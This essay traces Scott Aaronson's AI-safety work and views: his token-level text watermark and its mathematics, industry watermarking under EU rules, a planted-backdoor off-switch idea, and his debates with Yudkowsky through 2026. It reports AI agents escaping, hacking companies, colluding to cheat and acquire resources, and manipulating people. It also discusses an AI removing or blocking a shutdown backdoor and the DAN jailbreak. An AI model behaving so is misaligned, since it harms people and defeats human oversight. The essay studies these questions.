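Aaronson's main project at OpenAI was a watermark for text, a hidden statistical pattern that someone with a secret key can detect. When he tried to list the ways people might abuse GPT, he found that most of them, from cheating on essays to mass propaganda and impersonation, depended on hiding GPT's part in the writing. A way to prove where a text came from would make all of these harder.

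He told Filan about two alternatives. OpenAI could store everything GPT wrote and search it on request, but a clever person might use the results to find out what others had asked. Or someone could train a second model to tell human prose from machine prose. The detectors of early 2023 did better than chance, but they mistook parts of the Bible for machine output. Aaronson expected any given detector to get worse as language models wrote more like people.

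GPT writes one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the server normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. Aaronson's scheme keeps the probabilities but changes how the server picks the token. A cryptographic function takes the secret key, the last four tokens and a candidate for the next one, and turns them into a number *r* between 0 and 1. These numbers look random to anyone without the key. For every candidate, the server computes *r*^(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability GPT gave that candidate, and it emits the candidate with the highest result.

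Suppose GPT assigns "road" a probability of 0.8 and "street" a probability of 0.2, and the function gives them the numbers 0.3 and 0.9. Then "road" scores 0.3^(1/0.8), about 0.22, and "street" scores 0.9^(1/0.2), about 0.59. The server emits "street", even though GPT gave it the lower probability. If the function had given "street" a number below about 0.74, the server would have emitted "road".

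Over many draws, each token still appears exactly as often as GPT's probabilities specify. For any *x* between 0 and 1, a token with probability *p* scores at most *x* when *r* is at most *x*^*p*. Since *r* is uniformly random, this happens with probability *x*^*p*, so the density of the score at *x* is *p* · *x*^(*p* − 1). The probabilities of the other tokens add up to 1 − *p*, so the chance that they all score below *x* is *x*^(1 − *p*). Multiplying this by the density gives *p* for every *x*, and integrating from 0 to 1 gives *p* again, which is the token's chance of being chosen. When all candidates are equally likely, the rule picks the one with the highest *r*, which is the special case Aaronson had explained to students in his November 2022 lecture.

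The detector needs the key and the text, but not the prompt or GPT's probabilities. It recomputes *r* for each token and adds up ln(1/(1 − *r*)), which grows quickly as *r* approaches 1. In text without the watermark, each token adds 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, so a passage of 200 tokens scores about 200, with a standard deviation of about 14. The watermark favours tokens with a high *r*, which raises the score. If each choice were between two equally likely tokens, the average per token would rise to 1.5 and the passage would score about 300, seven standard deviations above the average for text without the watermark.

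The strength of the signal depends on how open GPT's choices are, as the expected scores under Aaronson's formula show.

| Choice at each step | Average per token | Total over 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One certain token | 1.00 | 200 |
| Two tokens, 0.8 and 0.2 | 1.38 | 275 |
| Two equally likely tokens | 1.50 | 300 |
| Ten equally likely tokens | 2.93 | 586 |

When the next token is certain, it is chosen whatever its *r* is, so it carries no signal. This makes a list of the first 200 prime numbers almost impossible to watermark. Aaronson proved a general bound in terms of entropy, a measure of how uncertain GPT's next token is. If the average entropy per token is δ and the detector may be wrong with probability α, the number of tokens it needs grows in proportion to (1/δ²) · log(1/α). Halving the entropy quadruples the number of tokens needed, while cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.01%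 only doubles it. The OpenAI engineer Jan Hendrik Kirchner built a prototype, and in practice a few hundred tokens gave a reasonable signal.

Small edits barely weaken the watermark, because changing one word affects only the few numbers that depend on it. Using more than four preceding tokens would make the pattern harder to notice but easier to break. Thorough rewriting or translation removes the watermark, and Aaronson had no defence against that. If OpenAI published the key, anyone could check a text, but anyone could also adjust a text until the detector missed it, or insert the watermark in text GPT never wrote. Aaronson did not know how to build a scheme in which a public key detects the watermark and only a private key can insert it. He also did not know how to hide a watermark inside a model whose weights are public.

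### From prototype to legal duty

OpenAI did not release the watermark. In April 2023 it commissioned a survey in which people worldwide favoured a detection tool by four to one, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Willison (2024). After that report in August 2024, OpenAI confirmed that the watermark existed but called it "trivial" to bypass, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector* (2024). The company also worried that the watermark could unfairly stigmatise non-native English speakers, who often use AI to polish their writing.

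Aaronson's one-year leave had been extended to two years and was due to end in the summer of 2024. That May, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who had recruited him, resigned, and OpenAI broke up their Superalignment team, to which he belonged. In *Openness on OpenAI*, Aaronson wrote that he would spend his remaining months on safety, for example by "shepherding watermarking toward deployment". He defended his colleagues' sincerity and said he had never found a smoke-filled room where people laughed at those who took safety seriously, but he acknowledged that bad incentives might override good intentions.

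Google moved faster, publishing a paper in October 2024 on watermarking text from models such as Gemini, as Axios noted in *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025). Its system, SynthID-Text, draws several candidate tokens from the model's distribution and compares them in pairs, using keyed pseudorandom numbers to choose one from each pair until a single token remains.

European law then pushed the rest of the industry to follow. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their output so that machines can detect it, as InfoQ reported in *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* that Anthropic had signed the accompanying code of practice and begun marking Claude's output worldwide.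 OpenAI followed in October with a system called textGrain. Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* that it covers eligible users in the EU, and that customers of OpenAI's programming interface (API) anywhere can opt in. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* still described text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

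In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, Aaronson traced Anthropic's scheme to SynthID, and SynthID to his own 2022 proposal, which as far as he knew was the first for a language model. He never published a paper on it, because by the time he started writing one, the field had absorbed the idea and moved on. In 2023 he had planned to persuade the few companies with the best models to adopt such safeguards. Google did so before the EU required it, but he failed to persuade OpenAI, where he had worked on the idea for two years.

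Writers complained about the new marks. Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Watermark' Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, rejected Anthropic's assurance that its watermark left the quality of the text unchanged. He thought it unacceptable for a tool to give up any clarity for the sake of hidden clues. This objection does not apply to Aaronson's own rule, which he proved keeps the exact probability of every token. However, his rule makes the same prompt produce the same text each time unless the server mixes in some true randomness, and doing so weakens the mark. Systems in use may also depart slightly from the ideal. A technical explainer, *Claude now watermarks its text*, describes the aim as keeping the distribution of text "(almost) unchanged".

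### Whether the work addresses the Orthodox worry

The watermark guards against people who misuse AI, but OpenAI had hired Aaronson with something closer to Yudkowsky's problem in mind. A theorem in complexity theory, IP = PSPACE, shows that a weak questioner can get reliable answers from an all-powerful but untrustworthy source by choosing its questions well. For example, a superintelligent alien could prove to humans in this way that White can always win at chess, if that were true. OpenAI hoped that people could check a superhuman AI by the same method. Aaronson told Filan that he never got this beyond an analogy. The theorem requires an exact mathematical statement of the claim being checked, and nobody has one for an AI being good to people. When Aaronson reported his progress on watermarking in his weekly calls with Sutskever, Sutskever would encourage him and then ask for the complexity-theoretic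 definition of goodness.

Another project dealt with an AI that resists control. Shafi Goldwasser and three other cryptographers had shown how to plant a backdoor in a simple two-layer neural network, so that a secret input triggers strange behaviour. Even someone who can see every parameter cannot find the backdoor without solving a problem that computer scientists believe is intractable. Aaronson proposed using such a backdoor as an off-switch that the AI could not find and remove. The AI might train a replacement without the backdoor, but it would then have to align the replacement with itself. It might also block any command to shut down, so the hidden behaviour would have to be something the AI sometimes did anyway. This proposal is the closest of Aaronson's to the Orthodox scenario. However, the proof covers only shallow networks, and it was an open problem whether it extends to deep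 ones.

His remaining projects were further from completion. "Minesweeper learning", named after the computer game, was about how a learner can explore safely when a wrong query could kill it. A theory of acceleration risk would predict when AI progress is about to become dangerous, though he admitted in his slides that he did not know what it should measure. He also studied why a learner concludes that emeralds are green instead of "grue", meaning green until 2030 and blue afterwards. Both hypotheses fit all the evidence so far, much as an honest AI and one waiting to betray its makers would behave alike until the betrayal.

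In 2024 a reader called hnau commented on Aaronson's post that technology companies often keep a "science project" going to placate senior staff, and hinted that Aaronson's work at OpenAI was an example. Watermarking has since spread, which rebuts the charge that it was useless but not the Orthodox complaint that it has little to do with extinction. Aaronson himself was modest about the work. He told Filan that he could spend five or ten years on watermarking alone without fully solving it, and he advised starting with a problem "more annoying than existential".

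Aaronson still thought such work was on the right path. He compared it to research on P versus NP, where people have solved many problems that any proof would have to solve, without knowing how much remains. The comparison fits interpretability better than watermarking. A watermark is a wrapper around the model, and Aaronson liked it because he could prove things about it without understanding what the model was doing. An Orthodox researcher would say that understanding the model is what matters, and Aaronson agreed that it was hugely important. He had hoped to contribute to that understanding, but found that progress came from experiments for which his skills gave him no advantage.

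Aaronson's priorities had shifted somewhat by the time he left OpenAI. In November 2023 the company's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. The episode convinced Aaronson that a bad feeling among safety researchers would not persuade anyone to slow AI down. He thought only dramatic evidence, from real life or a controlled experiment, would do that, so he gave more weight to research that looks for dangerous abilities before they cause harm.

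## Aaronson's positions from the Sydney chatbot to 2026

In February 2023, nine months before the upheaval at OpenAI, a chatbot called Sydney led Aaronson to ask what would justify stopping AI. Sydney was Microsoft's internal name for the new chat mode of its search engine Bing, which ran on GPT. It repeatedly told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and explained why his wife could not love him as it did. It also berated a Washington Post reporter who planned to publish their conversation. Meanwhile, ChatGPT's users had found they could get round its safeguards by telling it to play an evil character called DAN, short for "Do Anything Now".

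Many people wrote to Aaronson that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google were gambling with humanity's future. They asked what hope there was for GPT-6 or GPT-7 if OpenAI could not keep ChatGPT from playing a villain. He answered them in *Should GPT exist?*, where he found it ironic that people in AI ethics and people in alignment, who agreed on almost nothing else, were both concluding that generative AI should be shut down. He disagreed with both groups, "for now".

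### Reasons not to shut GPT down

His first reason was curiosity. For a million years, only humans and their close relatives had been able to hold an intelligent conversation. Now a second kind of entity could, and he wanted to learn whatever it had to teach. He accepted that people restrict some marvellous technologies, such as nuclear weapons, but those kill millions. A hundred million people had signed up for ChatGPT, and as far as he knew it had killed nobody. He thought wonder should outweigh fear until the harm reached at least, say, 0.001% of what people accept from cars, power saws and toasters.

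That is a good argument about the GPT of early 2023, but it provides little evidence about later models. Orthodox researchers expect a dangerous AI to look harmless until it can win, so they would predict the same clean record. In any case, Aaronson concluded only that people should hold off until they learned more.

He also worried that if researchers called every rude or mistaken answer a "dangerous alignment failure", the public would soon hear "AI safety" as a code word for elitists who wanted to keep the new toys for themselves. He wanted to reserve the term for cases where AI harmed someone or helped someone cheat, defraud or spread propaganda. He thought a ban would have its own dangers, because governments would have to enforce it, as they do in the war on drugs.

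His historical example was nuclear power. In his account, the activists of the 1970s and 1980s felt sure they were saving the world, but they made nuclear power so expensive that the world burned more fossil fuel, which helped cause the climate crisis. He qualified this by adding that global warming might prevent an ice age, in which case the activists would have saved civilisation after all. The example is a fair warning that caution can do harm. It is a weaker guide to a danger that would kill everyone, because a country that cancelled its reactors can still reverse that decision.

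Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe that the person would accept in return for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02". A commenter objected that nobody could reasonably put the actual risk below about 0.3, so someone with Aaronson's parameter ought to oppose GPT.

### Whether intelligence brings better goals

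On a trip to the San Francisco Bay Area soon afterwards, friends who feared AI told Aaronson they were glad he was working on safety at OpenAI, but wondered why he didn't seem more sad and defeated. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (March 2023), he called this an emotional question and gave an emotional answer.

Aaronson restated the Orthodox view in words a medieval peasant could follow. On this view, an alien may soon be much smarter than we are and may be plotting even if it has always been kind, so we must shackle or destroy it first. This sounded to him like the bullies who had tormented him at school, and like every persecutor of intellectuals and Jews. He had dropped out of high school and started college at fifteen, and had since tried to befriend people cleverer than himself instead of fearing them. Under the Orthodox view, he was supposed "to play the bully this time". If it did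 come to a war with an alien, he wrote, "I'd at least like to hear the alien's side of the story."

Aaronson expected that Yudkowsky could list at least thirty ways the comparison fails, such as the far greater gap in intelligence. The comparison also assumes that the feared party is innocent, which is the point in dispute. He used it to describe his mood candidly and did not offer it as a forecast.

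His argument against the orthogonality thesis was more substantial. He rejected what he called its "practically-relevant version" and proposed a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis" instead. The name is a geometry joke, because directions at right angles have nothing in common but directions at a slightly smaller angle overlap a little. Aaronson granted that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as some brilliant and well-read people care mostly about heroin, but he thought it normally takes some effort to separate intelligence from good goals to that extent.

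He based this on the effects of education, which has made people better at getting what they want but has also changed what they want. He credited it with widening their sympathies and helping to end slavery, though he allowed for exceptions such as A. Q. Khan, the engineer behind Pakistan's nuclear weapons. If the practical thesis were true, he argued, education would improve nobody morally, and it would be good for people who share one's values and bad for everyone else.

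Aaronson saw the Second World War as an enormous test of the thesis. He considered Germany's Nazi professors second-rate, apart from a few such as the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan. He believed the Allies won partly because their better cause attracted cleverer and more thoughtful people. The history is more complicated, since Stalin's Soviet Union was also on the winning side, and many of the Allies' best scientists were refugees whom the Nazis had driven out for being Jewish.

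Aaronson himself set out the strongest objection to his argument, that an AI could understand morality without caring about it. In the Orthodox story, the paperclip AI masters moral philosophy better than any human because this helps it deceive people, but it never applies what it has learned to its own goal. Aaronson answered, "I acknowledge that this is possible. I deny that it's trivial."

The commenter JimV, who mostly agreed with Aaronson, gave a reason why education may be a poor guide. People evolved both empathic and competitive drives, but engineers have to give an AI its drives. A teacher can therefore work on feelings a child already has, while a machine may have no such feelings. Another commenter, Guy Gauvin, feared that an AI would learn moral lessons as facts without taking them to heart.

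Aaronson also argued from the AIs that people were actually building. He asked whether ChatGPT's goal was to be helpful and inoffensive, to predict the next token, both, or neither. He suggested that powerful AIs might likewise have partial or changeable goals. If one of those goals was the pursuit of wisdom, he was enough of a moral realist (someone who believes there are moral truths to discover) to think that it would rule out killing people for the iron in their blood.

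An Orthodox reader could accept everything except the last step, because a mind that discovers a moral truth still needs a reason to act on it. The orthogonality thesis is only that intelligence and bad goals can go together, and Aaronson agreed that they can. He disputed how often training would produce that combination, but neither education nor the war is much evidence about that.

### Three figures

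Some readers had taken the Faust parameter for a forecast, and Mowshowitz asked Aaronson why he put the danger at "merely" 2%. Aaronson replied that his probability depended on the question. In 2022 he had put the chance of human extinction within a century, from any cause, at one in six or more. His new figure of about 2% covered only the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction.

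The two figures are compatible. If they cover the same period, AI would be the central cause in at most about an eighth of the futures in which humanity dies out. Aaronson expected AI to be involved in the others too, because from this decade on it would be part of everything. He imagined survivors of civilisation's collapse huddled around a fire, still arguing about how much AI had contributed, though a collapse with survivors would not count towards his 2%.

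The Faust parameter, by contrast, is the highest risk a person would accept. Someone could be willing to accept a 2% risk while believing that the actual risk was 50%, or zero. For Aaronson, the acceptable risk and the forecast risk happened to be about equal, which on its own would make the bargain barely acceptable. But he gave a similar or even higher probability to generative AI playing a central role in saving humanity, a benefit the Faust bargain leaves out. He favoured continuing AI research "with extreme caution". The first commenter, Shmi, asked how that differed from regular caution.

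### The pause letter

At the end of March 2023, more than a thousand people signed an open letter asking for a six-month moratorium on further scaling of models such as GPT, so that research on safety and interpretability could catch up. They wanted governments to impose the moratorium if necessary. The signatories included Elon Musk, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Gary Marcus. Yudkowsky went much further in his Time article, where he wanted governments to be ready to enforce an indefinite halt with military strikes on data centres.

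Aaronson responded in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, writing for himself and not for OpenAI. GPT-4 had just come out, and its abilities made calls for extreme caution seem "far from absurd" to him. He could imagine supporting a pause, perhaps after one major human tragedy caused by a generative model. But he had four questions before he signed anything, and he thought the Orthodox could answer all of them.

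| Aaronson's question to the signatories | The Orthodox answer, as he gave it |
|---|---|
| Would the same reasoning have stopped the printing press, radio or the Internet? | AI is different, because it could become to people what people are to orangutans |
| Why six months? | Six months is far too short, but better than nothing |
| When would it be safe to resume? | When people understand AIs well enough to explain mathematically why they won't do harm |
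| Were you mocking GPT as unimpressive until last week? | GPT-4 is extremely impressive, and that is why it is terrifying |

The last question was for signatories who had dismissed GPT as a "stochastic parrot", a program that strings words together without understanding them, but now called it a grave danger. Aaronson wrote that if GPT-4 was dangerous because it was too stupid, GPT-5 should be safer and companies should hurry to build it. A friend in academic AI who had long been sceptical of AI doom said he had signed because GPT-4 had made researchers' papers on the safety of ChatGPT obsolete within months. Aaronson wrote that a six-month pause might not save civilisation but would be just long enough for researchers to get papers into AI conferences.

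Aaronson found the Orthodox position consistent but did not believe it. He thought the story leading from a GPT-5 training run to the death of his children still had too many gaps. He could just as easily imagine GPT-5 saving the world, and he didn't see why the first story was a thousand or a million times likelier. A commenter called Pat correctly pointed out that justifying Yudkowsky's plan did not require such odds, because even a 50% chance of doom would be enough, but Aaronson's own estimate was far below 50%.

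One reader, Alexis Hunt, showed that a person could answer the four questions without being Orthodox. Hunt wanted to pause development for about eighteen months, and resume it once governments had rules for the problems they could already foresee, such as copyright. Hunt would have applied the same logic to any other technology. Hunt also criticised waiting for a tragedy, expecting most of AI's harm to show up only in statistics. The Orthodox object to waiting for a different reason, which is that the first real tragedy in their scenario kills everyone.

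On 1 April, in *Quips are what I've got*, Aaronson admitted that he had no belief system for deciding whether the world should pause AI. When people he respected disagreed completely, he could switch between their views, as one does with the duck-rabbit drawing. He told anyone who disliked the post to consider it an April Fools' joke.

### The change in 2025

Two years later, Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares gave Aaronson a draft of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a blog post of the same name, Aaronson recalled that around 2008 he had thought their worries comically premature. Since then, he wrote, AIs had lied to people in pursuit of a goal and hacked the criteria people used to evaluate them, as Yudkowsky had warned. He added that AI companies were racing one another and dropping their earlier safety promises. He concluded that anyone "empirically minded"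 should be moving towards Yudkowsky's beliefs, even without accepting all of them.

Aaronson now held that governments needed to be more cautious about AI, and that citizens should pressure any government that wasn't. He thought a reader who agreed with only a quarter of the book would probably reach the same conclusion. In the comments he explained what had changed for him since 2008, when he had asked Yudkowsky's followers what they wanted him to do about the danger. He still considered that a good question, but said that by 2025 it had straightforward answers, such as safety and transparency regulation and more alignment research.

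This is well short of the worldwide halt that Yudkowsky wants. Aaronson was also much less confident of doom. He did not know whether an AI's goals were independent of its abilities in the sense that matters in practice. When he read the book's scenario of self-replicating nanotechnology eating the surface of the earth within hours or days, "a large part" of him still protested that there must be bottlenecks. He continued to list uncontrolled AI alongside climate change, authoritarianism and nuclear war as crises to tackle one by one.

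That weekend he was due to debate Soares on the orthogonality thesis at LessOnline, a conference in Berkeley. The day before, he described the thesis in human terms as the belief that having a PhD makes a person no less likely to become a Nazi. He was sceptical of its strong forms but did not think the answer was obvious, a milder position than in 2023, when he rejected the practical version.

In February 2026 Aaronson announced that he would host Soares at the University of Texas for a talk and an "extremely lively" discussion of the book. He did not give his own view in the announcement. The next month he took his family to *The AI Doc*, a documentary about whether AI will destroy the world. In his review he called it their weirdest family film night, because the film repeatedly asks whether children alive today will grow up.

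### Rogue agents and misuse in 2026

Incidents that summer resembled the Orthodox scenario on a small scale. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recounted in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* how AI agents inside OpenAI broke loose in May, soon reached the internet and began hacking other companies in July. Groups of agents had worked together to cheat on their tasks and acquire resources.

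Yudkowsky and colleagues also mentioned a similar incident in July, in which an Anthropic model manipulated people. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published a report describing it as unsanctioned behaviour during a cybersecurity test.

In 2023 Aaronson objected to fearing an AI that hadn't "yet lifted a finger" against anyone. That objection no longer applied after the incidents of summer 2026. But those incidents do not settle the dispute about orthogonality, because an agent can break rules to finish its task without having any lasting goal of its own.

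An AI's skill at hacking is also dangerous when people use it. Yudkowsky and colleagues write that by March 2026, Anthropic had found that its model Mythos could hack at the level of a nation state. They describe Project Glasswing, which the company announced in April, as an attempt to prevent a cybersecurity crisis.

In 2022, Aaronson guessed that people using AI would be able to destroy the world decades before an AI could do so alone. Neither danger has come near that scale, so the guess remains untested.

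### The posts of autumn 2026

In September Aaronson went further than he had the year before. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, he recalled that in 2006 sceptical computer scientists, himself included, thought it implausible that a superintelligence would take over without warning. They said that AI agents would first escape and conspire to hack websites, and AIs would solve famous mathematical problems, and that would be the time to panic. Both things had now happened. An OpenAI model had just settled a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow with a million-dollar prize attached. Aaronson said he still held the position of a 2006 sceptic, updated for the news, and he wrote it out as three lines of the letter A.

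Aaronson conceded that Yudkowsky had been right, and he himself wrong, about the greatest challenge civilisation would face in their lifetimes. He also drew a comparison with religion again. Evangelical Christians in Texas expect Jews to accept Christ when he returns, which suited Aaronson very well because he could wait until Christ had returned before believing. He likened this to believing in powerful AI after it has solved dozens of open problems, which he called "the epistemic bare minimum".

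Aaronson's concession is about which problem matters most, and it does not commit him to Yudkowsky's view that AI will probably kill everyone. He wrote that it was still enormously uncertain what the rest of people's lives would look like. But he no longer seriously doubted that they would mostly revolve around AI and how well people directed its power towards human flourishing. In 2023 he had still insisted that AI, even as a central character, would interact with all the others.

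Aaronson's post of 7 October, *The Mathocalypse*, was largely about mathematics and how it felt to watch AI do it. The day before, OpenAI had released 372 results, including a proof of a conjecture that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards for as long as he had known her. On 20 November, in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, he reported that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had used the company's models to prove the hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about prime numbers. He mentioned that many of the smartest people he knew expected "the end of the entire known world" in 12 to 18 months, but did not adopt the forecast.

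In his 2023 defence of GPT, Aaronson argued that a language model smart enough to be "genuinely terrifying" would surely also be smart enough to prove deep theorems, perhaps including the Riemann hypothesis, and asked whether readers wouldn't like to find out. His argument doesn't imply that a model that proves the hypothesis must be terrifying, but the proof removed one reason for thinking that a terrifying model was far away.

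Four days later, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, he compared events to a terrifying rollercoaster and hoped he and his children would be glad to live in the world at the bottom. On 25 November he wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that the past week looked much as he had always imagined the beginning of an AI singularity, the point at which AI progress runs away from human control or understanding. He hoped it would "merely" be a singularity for hard mathematics, but he expected some of the new algorithms to break codes that people now rely on. He was also virtually certain that AI companies already had at least one major unpublished result in cryptography, though he did not know exactly what it was.
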